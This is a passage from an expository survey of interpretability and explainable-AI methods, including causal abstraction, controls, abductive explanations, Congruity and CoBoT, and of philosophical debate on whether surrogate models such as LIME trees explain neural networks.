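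No researcher would propose that algorithm, so finding it does little harm. Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it may store a "carry the one" variable. If it does, replacing the carry from 27 + 64, which is 1, with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this behaviour reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

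Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that the match is spurious:

- *Geometry.* They moved hidden states around the plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. The direction that separated carrying from non-carrying sums was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. For real agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, the two directions could line up.
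- *Deletion.* Removing the plane from the hidden state lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13.
- *Other amounts.* They trained maps to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. All of them succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases.

The last result is the most convincing, because nobody thinks that Llama's carry variable adds three, yet the method finds a match for that about as easily as for ten. The deletion test is weaker because the drop, though tiny, is larger than the random planes would suggest, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. None of this shows that Llama has no carry variable, since it might store one elsewhere or in non-linear form.

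The constraint is also hard to state exactly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues require the two directions to be "causally independent" before they call a feature parasitic, but they define this only informally. They suggest that it should usually be enough if the features are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other works. A stricter rule against using any direction that later layers ignore could reject real features. Wu and colleagues pointed out, in a reply to earlier work on such illusions, that a faithful representation may lie partly along these directions.

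### Controls

If a method finds an algorithm in an untrained network, finding it in the trained one is little evidence that the network learned it. An untrained network with the same design therefore makes a useful control. In the last section, this control showed how much of the match was due to the most flexible maps themselves.

A low score on the untrained network is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a spurious match. Changing 91 to 81 requires a direction that shifts a sum by ten, and such a direction probably exists only in a network that has learned to add. The carry map could therefore fail on an untrained Llama and still be spurious in the trained one.

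Another control keeps the trained network but replaces the candidate algorithm with an implausible one, as with the maps that made the carry change the answer by three. If implausible algorithms score nearly as high as the candidate, the candidate's score is weak evidence for it. In the addition task, the lowest score among the implausible amounts was 96.6%, so changing the answer by ten could have scored at most 3.4 percentage points higher.

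This idea comes from research on *probes*, small models trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. A flexible probe may memorise which words are nouns. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task in which they assigned labels to words at random. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the random one is less likely to have succeeded by memorising. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues have since applied the method to causal abstraction.

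Both controls still require judgement. A candidate that scores 95% when its control scores 50% looks good, but there is no agreed way to interpret 95% when the control scores 80%. The choice of control algorithm also matters, because any serious candidate will look good against a control that is too difficult for the map.

### Charging for the map

A researcher could count the map's complexity as part of the explanation instead of limiting the map in advance. Research on probes again supplies methods for this. One is to report accuracy at each level of complexity. Another is *minimum description length*, which adds up the information needed to state the model and to correct its mistakes, and selects the model with the smallest total.

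We can apply this standard to the tree and the three-unit XOR network. There are 16 pairs of base and source, each with a yes-or-no answer, so listing the answers takes 16 bits. The best linear map gets four wrong, and identifying them takes about 11 bits, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four items from 16. The linear map is therefore worth using only if it can be described in less than about 5 bits, which is not enough to specify even a few weights. A perfect non-linear map improves on the linear one only if its description is less than about 11 bits longer. Neither map supports the tree by this standard, because listing the answers would be shorter.

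The calculation also shows that a linear map needn't be simple. Each hidden state in Pythia-1B has 2,048 numbers, so choosing a direction means setting 2,047 free numbers, and in the gender experiment the map was trained on only 400 pairs of sentences. A rotation of the 16-unit layers in the equality network has 120 free numbers, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained it on over a million interventions.

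A penalty for complexity, on its own, favours empty explanations. For example, an algorithm might have a single variable, "the answer", which it computes in one step and then outputs. This algorithm matches the output layer of any network that gives the right answers. The map between them incurs no penalty, because the identity map is enough and there are no mistakes to correct. But the match gives no information about how the network reaches the answer.

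A researcher must therefore also count an algorithm's detail in favour of a match, and decide how much detail justifies a more complex map. Without the assumption of linearity, there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem that Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They point out that researchers on probes never settled their version of the question.

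### A guarantee instead of a match

The abductive explanations that Mattioli and colleagues contrast with surrogates avoid alignment maps altogether. For a model f and an input x, such an explanation is a set S of features such that, for every permitted input z,

if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x),

and the guarantee fails if we remove any feature from S.

An abductive explanation of XOR at (1,1) has to contain both features, because fixing only one does not determine the output. LIME and Shapley values could both give each feature a score of zero, depending on the neighbourhood or baseline. An abductive explanation needs neither a neighbourhood nor a baseline, but someone still has to decide which inputs are permitted.

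The choice of permitted inputs changes which explanations are valid for the skin-lesion network that relied on rulers. If every combination of ruler and border is permitted, the explanation for "melanoma" is that a ruler is present. An irregular border is not sufficient, because an image with an irregular border and no ruler gets a different label. But if rulers and irregular borders always occur together in the permitted inputs, either feature guarantees the label, so "the border is irregular" is also an abductive explanation.

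The procedure for finding a minimal set is simple in outline. It starts with all n features, tries removing each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the guarantee still holds without it. This takes n checks, each testing whether some permitted input agrees with x on the remaining features but gets a different output.

The computing time depends on how hard that question is to answer. It is easy for a decision tree, because we can follow every branch that fits the fixed values and check whether all the end points have the same label. It can be very hard for a neural network. ReLU units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so the question can encode any problem in propositional logic, including ones for which every known method may take exponential time. Solvers can still succeed on particular networks, but we can't rely on them to succeed on a large one.

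The check also depends on access to the model, because a solver needs its weights or branches. Someone who can only send queries has to try every combination of values for the free features. That takes about a billion queries for 30 yes-or-no features and is impossible for continuous ones. Sampling the combinations instead gives something like an anchor, which makes the output very likely but doesn't guarantee it.

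Computing an abductive explanation for a tree fitted to the network is faster than computing one for the network itself, but the guarantee then covers only the tree. To extend it to the network, one would have to show that the tree and the network agree on every input the guarantee covers.

A guarantee for every permitted input can also be stronger than users need. If a bizarre arrangement of background pixels would change a diagnosis, the explanation has to fix enough of the background to rule it out, and might then include most of the photograph. Even a short explanation covers only outputs, as the two loan trees showed.

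### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers sometimes need to know only whether two networks work in the same way. If a small network used the same algorithm as a large one, they could study the small one as a surrogate and apply what they learned to the large one.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test this. It calls an algorithmic description of a network an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. One network can fit several algorithms, but this method doesn't need to determine which is the right one, because it compares all the networks that implement each interpretation.

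Nobody can list all the implementations, so their procedure, called Congruity, samples them:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them. This produces variants that should still fit the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear function can translate the hidden states of one network into those of another, and back.
3. Check whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network.
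4. Repeat in both directions with many variants.

The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant. It is close to 1 if the other network is closer about half the time, so that you can't tell from the distances which network a variant came from.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflected how closely related the two algorithms were.

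They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the indirect object identification task from the last section. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit for this task, but that the circuits differ between the two families. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain the exceptions, such as the unexpectedly high score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium.

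The result with hand-written algorithms is good evidence that the procedure can work. The result with language models is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data. Either difference could make hidden states more alike within a family than between families, even if all the models used the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the two kinds of distance. In simplified form,

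distance between interpretations ≤ looseness of both interpretations + distance between hidden states + error terms.

An interpretation is loose if very different networks can implement it. If almost any network can, the first term is large, and we learn very little from similar hidden states. As they note, unrestricted alignment maps have this effect. The procedure also measures similarity with linear functions, so it may miss a resemblance between networks that encode the same variables non-linearly. And a high score does not identify which algorithm the two networks share.

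### What inputs and outputs alone allow

Someone who can only query a network cannot map, swap or delete its hidden states. Some of the constraints have a weaker version that applies to a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, but others have no equivalent.

| Constraint | Access it needs | Counterpart with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Simple alignment maps | Hidden states, and the ability to change them | None |
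| New cases | The same, plus inputs not used to fit the map | Fidelity on inputs not used to fit the surrogate |
| States the output depends on | The same | Whether changing an input feature changes the output |
| Controls | An untrained copy, or an absurd algorithm | Fitting the same kind of surrogate to a different model |
| Charge for the map | The map | Charge for the size of the surrogate |
| Abductive explanation | The model's weights or branches | Trying every input if there are few, otherwise sampling |
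| Congruity | Hidden states, and the parts that don't matter for the task | None |

A bank's auditor could easily run the control in the table by fitting one tree to the lending network and another to a model trained on shuffled decisions. If both trees had "income below £30,000" as their first test, that test might come from the data or from the procedure that grows trees, so its place in the first tree would be poor evidence about the network.

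Every test in the right-hand column gives the same result for any two networks with the same outputs, such as the XOR networks with different hidden units.

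## Can a surrogate explain without sharing the network's structure?

Scientists learn a great deal from models that are quite unlike the things they describe, and a surrogate might teach people about a network in the same way. Several philosophers therefore reject the demand for a structural match, or think a weaker link is enough. Whether they are right depends on what people want to infer. Someone who reads the loan tree might conclude that

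- the bank's network will refuse a certain applicant;
- the network would approve the same applicant if their income were £35,000;
- some internal state of the network records whether income is below £30,000, and changing that state would change the decision.

A surrogate can be used to predict a network's output, to predict the effect of changing an input, or to identify part of the network's mechanism. It could predict outputs well, and even the effects of changing inputs, while revealing nothing about the mechanism.

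### Idealised surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a surrogate describes the network wrongly if their outputs differ, and makes the network unnecessary if they never differ, because people could use the equally accurate surrogate instead. She would rather have people use interpretable models from the start, and holds that for many tasks these are about as accurate as opaque ones.

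A perfect surrogate may still be useful. If a bank found a decision tree whose outputs exactly matched its network's, it would have good reason to retire the network, but it could still use the tree to tell last year's applicants what would have changed their result. A local surrogate can also be perfect where it applies but useless elsewhere, like the linear surrogate that fits XOR around (1,1) but fails at (0,0).

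Imperfect surrogates are the harder case, and most surrogates are imperfect. Babic and colleagues say that they provide only "ersatz understanding". The philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends surrogates, reconstructs the objection like this:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the network.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the network's.
3. If both of these are true of a surrogate, it probably gives no significant understanding of the network.
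4. So surrogates give no significant understanding of networks.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because it would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it corrects for both, yet a student who learns only the simple law still understands something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

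Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*. Plain mistakes can make a model simpler too, so Fleisher suggests three signs of an idealisation, none of them conclusive, and finds all three in LIME:

- It makes the model simple enough to understand. A linear model is far easier to follow than a network.
- It marks what makes no difference. LIME greys out the parts of an image that had little influence.
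- It isolates the pattern people care about. LIME concentrates on inputs close to the original, and small changes are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

On Fleisher's account, people understand why a network refused a loan if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and they can use that information. A causal pattern is a regular way that changing one thing changes another. LIME's patterns connect inputs with outputs, so at best they help people predict how changing an input would change the output. Fleisher doesn't claim that LIME reveals the network's internal states.

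A surrogate with all three signs can still mislead. The sine target, for example, outputs 0 when a feature is present or absent but rises to 1 at intermediate values. LIME's surrogate for it is simple, fits every perturbed copy, and marks the feature as making no difference. Someone has to run the target on an intermediate value to discover the mistake.

Fleisher answers sceptics that scientists are in much the same position with all their models, and have to judge them by how well they predict and explain. The position is better for surrogates, because people can usually query the network as often as they like. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter and that well-supported surrogates may be rare at present, and argues only that nothing rules them out in principle.

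### Surrogates as toys and tools

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also thinks surrogates can provide understanding without resembling their targets, but denies that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. A *Galilean* idealisation simplifies a problem that is too hard for current methods, and scientists hope to restore the detail later. Restoring all the detail to a loan tree would only reproduce the network. An *Aristotelian* idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. But many small trees and rule lists can fit the same network equally well using different features, so a good fit doesn't show that a surrogate has found those factors.

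Páez goes further and says that surrogates have no known ground truth. That is too strong, because surrogates can be checked against the network itself. A tree that tests for rulers and one that tests for irregular borders may fit the skin-lesion network equally well, but showing the network a lesion with an irregular border and no ruler reveals which feature it uses.

Páez compares very simple surrogates to the toy models of science, such as Schelling's model of segregation, and treats them as tools. On this view, people understand a network if they can use it successfully, for instance by saying what the network would have done with a different input or how to get a different result. A surrogate represents the network because someone uses it for that purpose, an idea Páez takes from Suárez and Giere. It must also approximate the network reasonably well, and user studies must show that people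 can understand it. Such studies are scarce. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

The main example is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes-risk forest. In the tree, cholesterol and tobacco use together have a large effect on the classification, so patients can see which habits to change. In a user study, people answered more questions correctly with this tree than with a list of rules.

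This example shows how easily claims about the surrogate, the target and the world are confused. Correct answers to questions about the tree show that people understand the tree, but testing whether they understand the forest requires comparing their answers with what the forest does. Even if smoking less would lower the forest's score, it might not lower the patient's risk by a similar amount, since the forest learned correlations. Páez accepts that toy surrogates don't supply the missing causal knowledge, and suggests treating the patterns they reveal as something to investigate.

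The other two examples support Rudin's case more than they support surrogates. Jung and colleagues built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used two features, age and previous failure to appear in court, and did as well on 165,000 cases as random forests with 64 features. If a checklist performs that well, a court could use it instead of the forest. Letham and colleagues built short decision lists that predicted strokes about as well as some opaque models. But both groups fitted their models to data about people, not to the outputs of an opaque model, so these models aren't surrogates in the relevant sense.

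Páez says that toy surrogates help people understand which outputs the network gives for which inputs, but not the algorithm that produces them. A developer who wants to intervene on the algorithm needs other tools. For understanding outputs, a structural match between surrogate and network adds little, because people can test every prediction by running the network. LIME, which Fleisher defends, would not be enough for Páez, who thinks people can't make sense of explanations of single outputs until they have some grasp of how the whole model behaves.

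### Informing without resembling

The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends a similar view about the relation between networks and the world. In Schelling's model of segregation, simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and divided neighbourhoods can emerge even if nobody wants them. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) reports Sullivan's argument that the evidence connecting this model with how people really choose their homes matters, while the way a programmer implements it does not. She thinks the same is true of neural networks, and therefore that poor evidence of this kind limits our understanding of the world more than opacity does.

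Sullivan also thinks a network can be useful without being similar to its target. According to Oh and Jin, she thinks an interpretation that turns facts about the model into claims about the world is enough. We can apply this idea to surrogates by interpreting each end point of the loan tree as a claim about the network's decisions, such as "the network refuses everyone in this group". Anyone who can query the network can test that claim. This interpretation gives no meaning to the order of the tree's tests, so it doesn't justify concluding that the network checks income before debts.

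Oh and Jin report that for Sullivan falsehood alone doesn't deprive a model of its value, so we need some way to tell a helpful idealisation from a deceptive explanation. The difference depends on the user as well as the surrogate, because the same surrogate may be harmless to one user and deceptive to another. For example, the tree that tests for irregular borders was fitted to the network that relies on rulers. In a clinic where rulers and irregular borders always appear together, staff can use the tree to predict the network's labels, and the false suggestion about borders does them no harm. A second clinic that doesn't use rulers might buy the network because of that tree, and would then get wrong diagnoses. For the second clinic the explanation is deceptive, because the decision to buy depends on what the tree falsely suggests.

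The main objection to Sullivan is that good predictions backed by good evidence may still leave out what people want to understand. Boge and Mosig give the example of AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Extensive high-quality evidence connects the network with real proteins, but it doesn't reveal how they fold. Räz and Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim only for a weak kind of understanding, such as a better overview of a subject. They think that to understand why things happen, people also need to understand the network.

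Kieval objects that Sullivan likens the use of networks too closely to the use of toy models. Economists who use a toy model let its parts stand for parts of the world and reason about those parts, but people who use a typical network don't match its parts to parts of the world.

To show what is missing, Kieval draws on an account by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, on which an inference from a model to its target is justified only if scientists can

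- derive the conclusion from the model;
- interpret the model's parts using what they know about the target;
- show that the model, interpreted in this way, can answer their question;
- justify their measurements;
- rule out facts that would undermine the conclusion.

Philosophers could drop the requirement to interpret parts and let any inference from one thing to another count as representation, but Kieval worries that the term would then mean almost nothing. Otherwise, they would have to deny that many successful networks represent anything.

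Kieval's solution is to build knowledge of the target into the network's design. For example, AlphaFold 2 makes its estimated distances between amino acids satisfy the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C can't exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Real distances obey this rule, so the design gives scientists some reason to expect that the trained network has learned something general about proteins. But they can't tell from the design what any internal state represents, and the network might still rely on a coincidence in the data that obeys the rule.

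Each test in a loan tree names a feature and a value, unlike the parts of the generic network. But the tests describe facts about applicants, not states of the network. Someone who knows the network's design could use Kieval's idea when choosing a surrogate. For example, the two-unit XOR network uses only the sum of its inputs, which is a reason to prefer the counter to a tree that tests x₁ first. That reason comes from inspecting the network's weights and could not have been found by comparing outputs.

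### A surrogate that must fit every record

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) claim nothing about a network's hidden workings, on principle. They borrow from *constructive empiricism*, Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that agree with everything observable. On this view, someone who accepts a theory of electrons believes that it gets the observable facts right and commits to working with it, but doesn't have to believe that electrons exist.

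For a network, the view requires a surrogate that reproduces every recorded output, and a fixed procedure for repairing the surrogate when a new output doesn't fit. This is stricter than ordinary surrogate fitting, which tolerates some error, but weaker than van Fraassen's standard, which covers all observable phenomena, including those nobody has observed yet. Müller and colleagues also ask for a store of observations and enough documentation for an outsider to check the whole arrangement. They want to give developers, users and auditors one shared record, because each may now run a different explainer and get an incompatible answer.

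Their algorithm, the Constructive Box Theoriser or CoBoT, describes the network with boxes. A box is a range of values for each of a few features, together with a label. For each new input, CoBoT

1. runs the network to get a label, and runs LIME to find the features that count most in favour of that label, up to a maximum of three at first;
2. looks up the set of boxes it keeps for exactly those features, and starts a new set if there is none;
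3. changes nothing if the input falls in a box with the right label;
4. gives the input a box of its own if it falls outside every box, and then tries to merge the closest boxes with the same label, undoing any merger that would overlap another box;
5. breaks up the box if its label is wrong, gives each observation inside it a separate box, and merges again.

If two inputs have the same important features with the same values but different labels, no box can separate them. CoBoT then raises the maximum number of features by one and starts again from the stored observations.

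Suppose LIME selects income as the only important feature for four loan applicants. The network approves applicants with £40,000 and £50,000, so CoBoT merges them into one box, "£40,000 to £50,000: approve". The network refuses an applicant with £20,000, who gets a separate box. It then refuses one with £45,000, perhaps because of debts that LIME missed. CoBoT breaks up the approval box but can't merge any applicants again, because any merged box would include an applicant with the other label. This leaves four boxes with one applicant each. They fit every record, but an applicant with £42,000 falls in none of them.

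CoBoT did much better than this in the one test that Müller and colleagues report. The target network had four hidden layers of 32 units and sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups from seven measurements. Its accuracy was about 64%. After processing 4,177 animals, CoBoT had 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of features, and only 187 animals (4.5%) had required a change. No rule ever used more than three features.

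The perfect agreement is unimpressive because the procedure guarantees it whenever it finishes without an error. A table listing all 4,177 answers would agree just as well. It is more informative that 20 boxes are enough, but there is also a weakness. The 20 boxes are divided among 16 sets, so at least 12 sets contain a single box and therefore a single label. For any animal in one of these sets, LIME's choice of features already determines the label, and the limits of the box do not help distinguish between labels.

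LIME's role also means that one can't use the boxes to predict the network's output for a new animal. To find the right set of boxes, one must run the network to get its label, then run LIME on 5,000 altered copies. The surrogate avoids the second half of Rudin's dilemma because it agrees with every recorded output and still can't replace the network. But it doesn't support prediction, the most basic inference that a surrogate usually allows.

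Müller and colleagues also provide ways to query the boxes. One returns the box for an animal as the reason for its label. Another finds the nearest box with a different label, to show the user how the important measurements would have to change. It searches only within the same set of features, so for at least 12 of the 16 sets it returns nothing. When it does return a box, the user would still have to test the predicted effect of changing an input by running the network, because the other four measurements may matter too and LIME might pick different features after the change.

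Several surrogates can fit the same outputs using different rules, and Müller and colleagues include LIME's scores among the observations partly to reduce the number of surrogates that fit. But these scores are odd observations because they are coefficients of another surrogate, and so depend on the kernel width. Páez notes that repeating the sampling can also change an explanation of this kind.

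The comparison with electrons is also limited, because anyone who has the network's weights can observe its hidden states by recording the value of every unit for any input. Müller and colleagues allow the store of observations to include other measurements of the network, so an auditor with full access could add hidden states and require the surrogate to fit those as well. Leaving the mechanism out of the explanation makes most sense for auditors who can only send queries.

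### Testing an explanation, trusting an output

Boge and Mosig want explanations drawn from networks to meet the standards of scientific explanations, and above all to be testable. They use scurvy to show what a good explanation adds. Lemons cured it, and in 1797 the British navy began to issue them daily, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Researchers could explain the failures once they had identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective. People who knew only that lemons work could predict the usual result, but they needed to know about the vitamin to predict what would happen to boiled juice.

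Two projects go by the name of explainable AI. The narrow one explains how a network works. The broad one can also use a network to learn about the world, by asking which patterns in the data the network has exploited and what produces them. The same LIME output might serve either purpose.

An example from particle physics supports a conclusion that goes beyond predicting a network's outputs but stops short of identifying its mechanism. Physicists had trained networks to separate signals from background events. Adding quantities calculated from physical laws to the training data hardly improved performance, which suggests that the networks had already extracted this information. When the physicists statistically removed the information from the data, performance collapsed. They could conclude that the networks used the information, but not where the networks stored it or how they had acquired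 it.

Developers could test the skin-lesion network in a similar way by adding and removing rulers at random in the photographs they give it. If its accuracy collapsed, they would know, without matching anything to its internal states, that it relied on rulers. This would test the trained network itself. The physicists changed the training data, which produces a different network, so their results are about what networks of that kind learn from such data.

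In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) asks when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output. Advocates of transparency would trace how the algorithm produced it. Durán and Jongsma used their regress to argue against doing this with a surrogate, and *computational reliabilism* is the alternative. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the ways a research community comes to accept it.

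High accuracy alone does not justify a network's classifications. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier ranks one group above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their face, and that tracing the network's functions would not have exposed the problem.

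Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of explainers could object to that last point. An explainer might have revealed that the network relied on features with no scientific connection to crime, much as LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Explanations would then be one more source of evidence about reliability. This seems right, and it fits computational reliabilism well enough, since an explanation can provide that evidence without making the network transparent.

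Computational reliabilism can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis, but it doesn't justify inferences from a surrogate to the network and was never meant to. It is also little help to an applicant who accepts that the bank's network is reliable but wants to know what led to the refusal. However, one could hold explainers to the same standard by checking whether what they imply about networks is usually true. The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues provide evidence on this. In them, SHAP predicted how an output would respond to a change in input little better than guessing would.

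### When both links are perfect

Scientists who use explainers often want to learn about the phenomenon that a network predicts. Oh and Jin describe a chain with two links, the network's reliability about the world and the explanation's faithfulness to the network. They argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness together don't show how the phenomenon works. Testing reliability means comparing predictions with outcomes, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the network. Neither test compares the network with the phenomenon's structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

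Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. The two-unit XOR network then predicts perfectly whether the lamp is on. In a completely faithful explanation, the network adds the inputs, computes by how much the sum exceeds 1, and subtracts twice that amount from the sum. But the lamp's circuit doesn't add anything. Two wires run between the switches, and current flows only when both switches connect to the same wire. If someone cuts one of the wires, the lamp will work for only one of the two settings that used to turn it on, and nobody could work that out from the network, however well they understood it.

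If people have checked the network's predictions by flipping the switches, they are entitled to conclude that each switch controls the lamp. But any evidence that the network has captured some of the lamp's causal structure then comes from an experiment on the lamp. Oh and Jin say the chain always needs outside support of this kind, along with established theory and evidence from similar systems whose workings are known. They agree with Durán that reliability is enough to justify believing a prediction, but they object to using it to support a claim about mechanism. More detailed explanations don't support such a claim either, because even a complete account of a network's circuits describes only the network.

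Oh and Jin allow for a more modest use. Following Sullivan, they distinguish explanations of how something *actually* happens from explanations of how it could *possibly* happen. A reliable model and a faithful explanation can suggest a possibility worth investigating, but this still requires outside knowledge, because neither separates features that matter to the phenomenon from accidents of the data. A faithful explanation of the skin-lesion network would show that it relies on the ruler, but recognizing that rulers don't cause melanoma requires knowledge of dermatology.
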